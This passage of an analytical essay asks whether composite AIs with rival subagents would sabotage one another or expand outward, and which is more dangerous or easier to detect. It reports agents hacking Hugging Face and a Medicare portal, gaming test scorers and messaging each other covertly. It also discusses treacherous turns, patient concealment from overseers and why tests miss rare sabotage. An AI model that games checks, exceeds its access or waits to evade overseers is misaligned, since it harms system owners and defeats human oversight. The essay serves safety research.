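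A subagent might also steer training so that it weakens a rival. This is more speculative than the other forms of sabotage, because the subagent would have to be situationally aware. But it would give the subagent an advantage in every later task, while degrading the rival's work spoils only one. The AI's behaviour might also become more consistent, since fewer subagents would be competing to control it.

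### The cost of guarding against sabotage

Sabotage also does harm when the other subagents defend themselves against it. Writing about companies, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) define influence costs as the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, plus the losses from the organisation's efforts to control this. In a composite AI, subagents that distrust each other might check every report twice or ignore reports they can't check. The system would then be slower and less well informed even if no subagent had lied.

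Organisations can limit these losses by leaving less to anyone's judgement. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that employees waste time trying to influence managers who have discretion, so it is efficient to limit that discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect who gets what but matter little to the organisation. Subagents might similarly settle on fixed turns or fixed shares of computing time. An AI that followed such rules wouldn't seem erratic, but it could seem strangely rigid, for instance by giving half its time to a project that no longer needed it.

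Milgrom and Roberts also help explain why subagents might not be able to end sabotage by contract. An enforceable contract can depend only on information that the parties share and a court can verify. Subagents have no court, and one that quietly withholds a forecast may leave nothing for the others to verify.

### An AI that undoes its own work

An AI's behaviour would be most clearly erratic if its subagents took turns controlling the whole. Suppose overseers ask an AI to move $100,000 from bonds to shares in 100 transfers of $1,000. Subagent A wants to do this, but subagent B prefers bonds and moves $1,000 back whenever it has control. If they alternate, the AI will have paid 100 transaction fees without changing its investments. Each transfer serves the goals of the subagent that made it, but no single goal would explain the whole sequence.

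If control passed between A and B in a less regular way, the outcome could also differ each time overseers gave the AI the task. Overseers can measure such differences without looking inside the system, so they could use them to test for internal sabotage. If it is common, an AI's mistakes should vary a lot between runs.

### How Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed a measure of this variation, although they weren't looking for subagents. They wanted to know whether advanced AIs will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

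Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

If the model passes a pass-or-fail test in a share r of its runs, the total error is 1 − r, the squared bias is (1 − r)² and the variance is r(1 − r), so error incoherence is r. It is 0 for a test that the model fails every time and 0.9 for a test that it fails in one run out of ten. Over many tests, error incoherence is the average pass rate, with more weight on the tests that the model fails more often.

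The idea goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the later paper. He doubted the common assumption that AIs will pursue a single goal more consistently as they become more intelligent, since humans are intelligent but often undermine their own plans. To test this assumption, he had four volunteers list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Within each category, raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent.

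He called this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also pointed out that people may find a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions. His instructions were also ambiguous, because he asked raters to judge both how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. A single goal poorly explains the behaviour of someone with many unrelated interests, but that person may not sabotage any of them.

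### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues did their experiments in summer 2025. They used three frontier models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which go up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions
- MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from which they took 5,700 questions
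- SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems for models to fix using tools
- questions about safety, such as whether a model would resist being disconnected

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question or task. On one question about disconnection, which they chose because its answers varied so much, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample.

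Their most robust finding is that error incoherence rose with the average length of the models' reasoning on a question and, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions. This relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones got more answers right.

Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions. Each software test either passes or fails, so a larger share of the failures in the longer runs were on tests that the model often passed, rather than on tests it nearly always failed. When they instead gave the models a larger reasoning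 budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. Incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models on MMLU.

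Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a more controlled experiment, in which they trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size, apparently because the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

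In their blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They suggest that variance builds up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it, but they didn't test what causes the variance.

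### Objections and replies

One critic objected that the paper doesn't measure incoherence in the ordinary sense. By its measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, though it is almost always right, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The critic also thought the paper overstated its results on model size, since coherence stayed level or improved with size in most of the experiments. In the experiment with small networks, the smaller ones missed the target because they couldn't reach it, so the result is little evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue a different goal.

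Another critic argued that the experiments don't settle why longer reasoning goes with more varied answers, even among answers to the same question. A short argument might make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one could support any of them. The link would then come from how the questions work, and we would learn little about the models from it.

In response to the criticism, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that they had studied only how consistent a model's errors are across samples, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. They revised the text and adopted the term "error incoherence". But they defended their central claim, arguing that a powerful model whose errors are mostly variance is safer than one whose errors are mostly bias, because its unwanted goals are less likely to stay the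 same across copies and over time. They also argued that scheming would show up as bias, because a scheming AI would keep causing the same unwanted outcome.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises a different objection by separating three kinds of failure. An agent might lose track of something important that it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have values that are wrong for the situation. The essay predicts that lost information causes most of the variation and proposes a test, but reports no results from it. Researchers could repeat the important information just before the model decides and see whether it still makes the mistake. If this fixed most of the errors, there would be little need to explain them by conflict between subagents.

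There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of the experiments yet, but related studies also find that capable agents fail inconsistently on long tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines repeated runs of agents from 11 model families. Successful runs of a task tend to use tools in similar ways, and random choices during text generation can make an agent drift from this pattern and fail a task it can do. The drift was gradual and didn't come from a single early mistake. The conclusion that drift causes failure assumes that the randomness is unrelated to anything else that affects success.

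*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that mistakes cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, but only 3.0% of the time after a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) predicts that outcomes will vary more on long tasks because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

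An agent that made one bad assumption and kept building on it would produce a cluster of wrong steps. A subagent that took control for a while would too, but the first explanation is simpler and seems enough for now.

### Why error incoherence is weak evidence of sabotage

Error incoherence reveals little about conflict inside an AI, as the transfer example shows. The table below gives the results of moving $100,000 from bonds to shares under different assumptions about who is in control. When B controls a transfer, it moves the money from shares to bonds instead.

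| Who controls the transfers | Average amount moved | Standard deviation between runs | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B blocks every transfer | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| A and B alternate | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| A or B, by coin toss before each transfer | $0 | $10,000 | 1% |
| A or B, by coin toss before each run | $0 | $100,000 | 50% |
| B in one run out of ten, otherwise A | $80,000 | $60,000 | 90% |
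| A single agent that misreads the instruction in one run out of ten | $80,000 | $60,000 | 90% |

A and B keep the same goals throughout, but error incoherence ranges from 0% to 90% depending on how control passes between them. The AI most obviously undoes its own work when they alternate, yet error incoherence is then 0% because it does so in the same way every time. Incoherence is highest when B rarely gets control. The last two rows are identical, even though one system contains a saboteur and the other is a single agent that sometimes misreads its instructions.

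Low error incoherence is therefore no sign that an AI is free of sabotage. A subagent that always blocks the same action causes a consistent failure, which counts entirely as bias. The subagent that wants 10 extra units of computing time also causes a consistent failure. Whenever the project needs 40 units, this subagent reports a high need and the others spend 65.

High error incoherence is weak evidence of sabotage, because ordinary noise also produces it. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI in ten is internally sabotaged, and that high error incoherence appears in 60% of these AIs and 50% of the rest. An observer who finds it should then raise the probability of sabotage from 10% to only about 12%.

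The table also bears on the claim that a scheming AI would show bias in its errors. This holds if the schemer is always in control, but a scheming subagent that controls one run in ten would mostly add variance, even though it pursues the same goal whenever it is in control. Overseers might then dismiss purposeful errors as random.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they need a well-defined right answer to measure bias. Their method therefore can't reveal much about open-ended or hidden goals, and a subagent's goals would usually be both. They gave each software agent a single score for the state of its work at the end of a run, which would miss any work the agent had done and then undone.

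Researchers could use Lazear's model to design a more informative experiment. If subagents sabotage each other to win influence, they should do so more when the winner gains more influence, whereas a merely noisy agent has no such reason to change. Researchers could vary how much control the most successful subagent gets over the next task, and measure how much the subagents damage each other's work. They would have to measure the damage separately from the overall score, because a larger prize also encourages effort, which could hide the extra sabotage.

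## Which case leaves the AI more capable of large-scale harm?

All else being equal, internal sabotage should leave a composite AI less capable of large-scale harm than outward expansion would, because a subagent does nothing else while it is obstructing its rivals. An economic model of conflict supports this under certain conditions, and so do some experiments with groups of language models. The main reasons for doubt are that an AI can cause a severe accident without any plan, and that some kinds of internal competition make a system more capable.

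### Münster's model of conflict on two fronts

When a company's departments compete for the budget, the people in each department often also compete over their department's share. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2004) models both conflicts happening at once and taking time away from useful work.

In the model, n identical members form G groups of m = n/G members each. Each member divides one unit of time between production (e), conflict within its own group (x) and conflict with other groups (y), so e + x + y = 1. Total output is the members' total productive time raised to the power h. If h is 1, doubling productive time doubles output.

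The groups then divide the output, and the members of each group divide its share. This depends on four parameters:

- δ is the part of the output that the groups fight over. They split the rest equally.
- γ is the part of a group's share that its members fight over. They also split the rest equally.
- b is how decisive external conflict is, meaning how strongly a group's share responds to the time its members put into the fight.
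- a is how decisive internal conflict is, in the same sense.

Münster treats δ and γ as measures of how incomplete contracts are, because no one needs to fight over what an enforceable agreement has already allocated.

A member's payoff is the total output, times its group's share, times its own share within the group. Each member shifts its time between the three activities until none of them offers a better return than the others. When everyone behaves alike, a little extra time raises a member's payoff at the following rates, relative to the payoff's current size:

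- aγ(m − 1) / (mx) for internal conflict
- bδ(G − 1) / (ny) for external conflict
- h / (ne) for production

Each rate falls as the member spends more time on that activity. Setting the three rates equal, and using the fact that e, x and y add up to 1, gives:

y = bδ(G − 1) / D

x = aγ(n − G) / D

e = h / D

where D = aγ(n − G) + bδ(G − 1) + h. The formula for x holds for every member, but those for y and e give only group averages, since a group can share out that work among its members in any way.

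Suppose there are two groups of four and all the parameters equal 1. Then D is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the members spend 75% of their time on internal conflict, 12.5% on external conflict and 12.5% on production. Internal conflict takes up the most time because a member keeps everything it wins from the rest of its group, but shares what it wins from the other group with three others and what it produces with seven others.

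Now suppose the members fight over only a tenth of their group's share, so γ is 0.1. The table below compares the two cases and includes the same comparison for groups of eight.

| Groups | γ | Internal conflict | External conflict | Production | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of four | 1 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Two groups of four | 0.1 | 23% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 3.1 |
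| Two groups of eight | 1 | 87.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 1.0 |
| Two groups of eight | 0.1 | 41% | 29% | 29% | 4.7 |

In groups of four, less infighting triples both output and external conflict. If a composite AI works like this, ending internal sabotage would make it more productive and more aggressive towards outsiders.

The larger groups show that when members fight over everything, doubling their number adds nothing to total output, because the extra infighting uses up all the time the new members add. Adding subagents to an AI whose subagents fight this much would make it more capable only if something limited the infighting.

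### How well does the model fit an AI?

One can apply the model to an AI by treating the composite AI as one group, its subagents as that group's members, and the overseers as the other group. External conflict then stands for the AI's attempts to take resources or control from the overseers. This is only an analogy, because an AI and its overseers don't normally fight over goods they produced together, and subagents may differ greatly in ability, while the members in Münster's model are identical.

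The formulas also change γ for both groups at once. In the example, the overseers stop fighting among themselves when the AI's subagents do, so each side still gets half the output. Letting only one group become more united would be more realistic. If γ is 0.1 for the united group of four and 1 for the other, and the other parameters stay at 1, the same conditions imply that the united group spends about 24% of its time on external conflict, up from 12.5%, and gets 59% of the output. The divided group spends 84% of its time on infighting and produces nothing. The united group's time on external conflict nearly doubles, instead of tripling as it does when both groups unite, partly because the united group now does all the production.

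Münster calls the link between internal peace and external conflict the reversed group cohesion effect. In the ordinary effect, sharper conflict between groups reduces conflict within them. He notes that the evidence from real groups is much more doubtful for the reversed effect than for the ordinary one.

Both effects also disappear in a version of the model where the prize has a fixed size and members can buy unlimited effort at a constant price. If the prize is worth v, each member's external effort is then (G − 1)bδv / n², which doesn't depend on γ. Whether infighting weakens an AI's outward push may therefore depend on whether its resources are scarce. An AI with a fixed allotment of computing time has to choose between the two conflicts, but one that can rent more servers could pursue both.

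Infighting can still discourage expansion in that case, but only if the subagents expect to fight over the proceeds later. *Distributional conflict in organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2007) models companies whose divisions compete for shares of a prize, after which the members of each division compete over its share. In a simple version with two divisions of four members each, the members use up three quarters of their division's share fighting over it. A gain is therefore worth only a quarter as much to them as it would be if they shared it peacefully, and they put only a quarter as much effort into winning it.

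### Saboteurs in groups of language models

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how much damage one bad member can do to a group of separately running language models. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, they put one faulty agent into each of six systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions to make it produce errors that were hard to spot, or altered its messages before the other agents received them. The tasks were programming, maths problems with hidden traps, translation and judging the quality of texts.

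The damage depended on how the agents worked together. Performance fell by 23.7% on average in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat systems, where the agents discuss the work as equals. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where an agent at the top can compare several answers. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical systems (12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

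Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%. One linear system of three agents solved 76.2% of programming problems normally, but only 43.3% when one agent had faulty instructions. Faulty agents also did more damage when they gave instructions to others than when they carried them out. This suggests that a composite AI's capability depends on which subagents are saboteurs as well as how many.

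*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and a task that gave the agents no time to pause. Four agents ran a kitchen in a version of the video game *Overcooked* and had three minutes to serve as many soups as they could. In most episodes, one of the four had hidden instructions to misbehave and did so about 30% of the time.

Teams without such an agent served 7.4 soups on average. Teams with one served 6.3 when the bad agent took over its teammates' jobs, 6.0 when it promised one thing and did another, and 4.7 when it left half-prepared ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. A part-time saboteur in a team of four thus reduced output by 15% to 36%.

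*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* provides evidence to the contrary. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams rank 15 objects by how useful they would be for surviving a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. They gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the results hardly got worse. The agents tended to compromise, which diluted the saboteur's influence.

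Compromise also diluted the best member's influence. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they could have achieved by following whichever member did best on each problem. A composite AI that decides by averaging might therefore be hard to sabotage, but it would already have lost some capability. Averaging also helps little with tasks such as programming, where half of one solution combined with half of another may not run.

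Unlike the subagents in the bargaining example, all these saboteurs had instructions from researchers to do damage and had nothing to lose by it. A subagent that wants influence over a system has some reason to keep the system useful. In the example, sabotage benefited the subagent only if it destroyed less than a fifth of the total. Sabotage between rival subagents could therefore be milder than in these experiments, although it could also be more skilful.

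Groups of language models also lose a lot of capability without any saboteur. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined seven systems whose agents were supposed to cooperate, and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. It sorted the failures in 1,642 records of the systems' work into 14 types, under three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. Agents withholding information from each other, the type most like sabotage, accounted for only 0.85% of the failures. A composite AI whose subagents had stopped fighting could still be much less capable than its parts would suggest, at least until the subagents learned to coordinate.

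### What it costs to guard against rivals

In half of their episodes, Heo and colleagues told the other agents to identify whoever was causing a problem and correct them directly. This raised the output of the team whose bad agent misplaced ingredients from 2.7 soups to 4.8. But output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0 in a team with no bad agent, because its members mistook ordinary delays for failures and kept interrupting each other. Under this strict monitoring, the healthy team did barely better than the sabotaged one. These figures are rough because the paper's averages for similar conditions don't all match.

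Huang and colleagues found a defence that sacrificed much less performance. They told agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that checked every message. In the programming system with a linear structure, this recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to faulty instructions, and it did no harm when no agent was faulty. The results probably differ because a programming team can stop to check its work, while in the kitchen every interruption uses up cooking time. Distrust among an AI's subagents should therefore reduce its capability most when it has to act quickly.

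Human organisations provide evidence over longer periods. Inderst and colleagues describe a conflict at the American retailer Sears between its buyers, who bought goods from suppliers, and its store managers. If a drill cost a supplier $9 to make, the buyers would tell the supplier to charge the stores about $18 and send part of the difference to a fund the buyers controlled. Sears ended up with higher prices than its competitors, and customers lost interest. The suppliers kept some of the money, so outsiders gained from the infighting.

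Armies are a closer comparison, because they can do large-scale harm and rulers often weaken them on purpose. A ruler who fears a coup may promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, restrict their training, prevent units from communicating freely, and create rival forces to watch each other, which political scientists call coup-proofing. A dominant subagent that wanted to stay dominant could similarly have reason to keep the others weak and poorly informed.

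Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their war in the 1980s. She argues that practices like these explain much of why some of the armies fought badly. Iraq's army improved late in the war, after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of his restrictions on it. Because the improvement happened within one army, it is harder to attribute to the country's wealth or culture.

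*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, 2011) compared the losses that opposing armies inflicted on each other. The more a country had coup-proofed its army relative to its enemy, the worse that army tended to do. This is a correlation, and countries where coups are likely may have weak armies for other reasons too.

But an army that fights badly can still do enormous harm. Iraq's war with Iran lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Talmadge, Pilster and Böhmelt measured how armies perform against other armies, but an army that would lose to another army can still kill defenseless civilians. Similarly, an AI weakened by infighting might fail against well-prepared overseers but remain very dangerous to everyone else.

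### Does cooperation make an AI more harmful?

Most of these experiments measure useful work, and a group that does more useful work doesn't necessarily do more harm. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to harm. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of cooperating agents running on the same model. In ten, the agents wrote business proposals for situations where real American companies had got into trouble with regulators, for instance over discriminatory lending. In another, they wrote software to recommend news articles in a setting where fake news attracted more readers.

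The teams did better on the business goals but kept less closely to the ethical guidelines that the model's developer had trained it to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap was due to single agents refusing the task more often, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model would show one.

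When some agents in the teams refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on without them. The refusing agents had no veto, so their opposition didn't change the final proposal. If they had been able to block it, as a subagent with a veto could in a composite AI, the team would have been less effective and probably less harmful.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that agents in a team tend to stick to their assigned tasks. They often ignored harmful outcomes that they would have addressed if working alone, and having them review each other's work didn't reliably solve this. Such a team is more dangerous than its members would be individually, even though it isn't sabotaging anything or pursuing power.

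### When competition makes a system more capable

Infighting doesn't always lower capability. Some of the systems that Huang and colleagues tested did better when the researchers inserted errors into an agent's messages. The largest gain was 12.1%, for a GPT-3.5 debate system that judged the quality of texts. With GPT-4o, the gain was at most 4.2%. In some cases, an obvious error made the other agents ask for a correction, and the faulty agent then also fixed mistakes that had been there from the start. In others, the error ended a repetitive discussion. Agents instructed to make hidden errors rarely improved performance.

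A composite AI might also learn from its subagents' rivalry which of them to rely on for a given task. Inderst and colleagues note that, similarly, head office may learn how productive a division is from the effort it puts into lobbying for resources.

In market economies, competition for customers often leads companies to make better and cheaper products. This works partly because the law stops them from sabotaging each other, so they mostly have to win by producing something people want. Münster's model excludes this benefit because a member can't increase its share by producing more. In Lazear's model of promotion contests, by contrast, rivalry increased both effort and sabotage.

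Internal competition should weaken an AI if its subagents win influence by damaging each other's work. But if they win it by outperforming each other, and can't easily interfere with each other, competition could make the AI more capable, including of causing harm. Developers who prevent sabotage between subagents without checking what the subagents want might end up with an AI that is more capable of harm.

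### Accidents don't require a plan

Even if sabotage makes an AI less capable, the AI can still cause severe accidents. Hägele and colleagues raised this possibility for models whose errors vary between runs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a work on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, argues more broadly that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that all work as designed. Rival subagents would add to this danger. For example, a subagent in a chemical plant might unintentionally cause an explosion by hiding a temperature reading to make its rival look incompetent.

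An AI agent can do damage that serves nobody. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test of AI agents that had their own email accounts and extensive control over their machines. A researcher who wasn't the owner of one agent asked it to keep a secret, and later pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after she had twice approved the idea, it reset its entire email setup. This cut off its own access to email, and it didn't properly check whether the secret was gone. The harm was minor, and the agent wasn't a composite AI with known rival parts, but the damage depended on what the agent had access to rather than on skill at planning.

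Planned harm is very sensitive to a loss of reliability. Suppose an attempt to take control of a power grid requires 20 consecutive steps to succeed. If an AI has a 95% chance of completing each step, the plan succeeds 36% of the time. If infighting lowers that chance to 80%, the plan succeeds only about 1% of the time. But the expected number of failed steps rises from one to four, and each failure could cause an accident. Infighting would hinder the plan less if the AI could retry failed steps or if a single subagent could carry out the plan alone.

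In this example, internal sabotage makes a deliberate takeover much less likely and accidents more likely. This is usually a good trade for overseers, because what an AI already controls limits how much harm an accident can do, while a successful expansion raises that limit. The trade gets worse as overseers give the AI more control from the start. If it already runs a city's power grid, a mistake could black out the city. If many copies run similar grids elsewhere, the same fault could affect all of them at once.

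## Which case is easier for overseers to detect?

Outward expansion is probably easier to detect than internal sabotage, because an AI can't acquire much outside itself without leaving traces on accounts, networks and machines that people watch. But those traces help overseers only if somebody reads them in time. OpenAI took nine days to learn what its agents had done in one incident in the summer of 2026, and about two months in another. An AI that plans coherently might also put off expanding until discovery no longer mattered.

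Internal sabotage mostly shows up as worse work, which has many other causes. Evaluators can sometimes detect it, though. Auditors with enough access have found objectives that other researchers had hidden in a model.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and on 13 July the company locked out the agents that were still active. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents but didn't know which model they ran on.

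The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert pointed OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, and it recognised one of OpenAI's servers from its own investigation. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the attack about a week before OpenAI, the agents' overseer, discovered its own part in it.

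Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Its agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May, and one team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service by overloading it. OpenAI repaired the damage, closed some of the gaps and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

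The other incident came to light even more slowly. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was looking up public medical spending bypassed blocks and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. The portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that an Australian inquiry will examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

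Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from press reports and OpenAI's statements. OpenAI found the access in mid-August while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the government at a public inbox on 10 September. The agency that received the email took another five days to notify Australia's cybersecurity authority.

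| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 18 June | 11 July |
| Owner of the system notices | Not before OpenAI's email | By 13 July |
| OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible | Mid-August | 20 July |
| OpenAI tells the owner | 10 September | 20 July |
| Public learns of the breach | 24 September | 16 July |

Overseers' chance of noticing in time depends on how quickly the harm grows as well as how quickly they find out. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A nine-day delay is far longer than that.

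These delays may also be shorter than is typical, because we only know about the incidents that somebody discovered. OpenAI might never have found the Medicare access if the attack on Hugging Face hadn't prompted it to look. But both incidents happened before OpenAI tightened its monitoring, so future delays could be shorter.

### Was the July swarm a composite AI?

Two employees of METR, which assesses what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the July attack at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

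Many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods, and much of what they did afterwards was an attempt to fool that check.

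They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack at its peak. The agents could have several reasons:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials
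- 25 were following an assignment from another agent
- 21 wanted to help their peers

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60% and finding solutions or records for around 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were hard to tell apart. Hugging Face had earlier interpreted the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Its forensic account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions and draws on logs from a sandbox the agents had used. Overseers may therefore have a detailed record of what an AI did and still be unsure why it did it.

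The swarm loosely fit the definition of a composite AI for a few days. OpenAI had launched the agents separately and meant to keep them isolated, so nobody designed them as one system. But once they could communicate, they divided up the work, appointed coordinators and agreed on ways to veto each other's plans. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have achieved alone. An observer could also have predicted much of the swarm's behaviour by assuming its goal was to get impossible tasks marked as passed.

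There was much less competition than cooperation. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. They had separate tasks but wanted much the same thing. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The recruiters for these experiments looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets, and pressed some of them by arguing that they had no chance of passing anyway. These agents had poor alternatives, so they had little reason to hold out. The swarm is good evidence that agents with different tasks can agree to expand, but it provides little evidence about subagents whose goals really conflict.

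### An AI that waits

The agents in the July swarm made little effort to avoid discovery by people. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were thinking about human investigators. OpenAI still needed nine days to connect the agents to the attack.

An AI that did think about human investigators might not expand until it was ready. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A weak AI has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, because its developers would otherwise shut it down or change it. It loses this reason once it is strong enough that they can't. Overseers would therefore expect good behaviour during testing from both a friendly AI and a hostile one, and couldn't use it to tell which they had.

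Paul Christiano described a version with no single schemer in *What failure looks like* (2019). He suggested that training might produce influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, which would do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence. These patterns could spread through many automated systems, which could behave well for years until a shock such as a war or natural disaster made many of them fail together. He thought overseers could suppress the patterns only while they understood more than the systems that had them.

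A patient AI would be harder to catch. Suppose overseers have a 10% chance of noticing each unauthorised acquisition. An AI that makes 20 small acquisitions will go unnoticed 12% of the time, while one that waits and makes a single decisive acquisition will go unnoticed 90% of the time. The difference would be smaller if decisive acquisitions were more conspicuous, which they probably are.

Waiting should be harder for a composite AI, though, because any impatient subagent could spoil the plan. If a single agent has a 95% chance of keeping to a plan each month, its chance of lasting a year is 54%. If five subagents each have the same monthly chance and any one of them can give the plan away, their chance of lasting a year is about 5%. This assumes that the subagents fail independently, which copies of the same model often won't. Subagents that have merged into a single agent no longer have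 this weakness.

An AI also wouldn't need to hide some forms of expansion. If overseers keep granting it wider permissions because it does good work, their records show every step as their own decision, and they could see all of it without recognising it as a problem. Christiano's influence-seeking patterns would gain most of their influence this way.

The July attack is therefore reassuring only about AIs that act before they can get away with it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last.

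### Why tests miss sabotage

A subagent that rarely interferes with its rivals is easy to miss. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it won't appear in 100 independent tests. The table below gives this chance for different failure rates.

| How often the failure occurs | 100 tests | 300 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 37% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
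| 1 in 1,000 runs | 90% | 74% | 5% |
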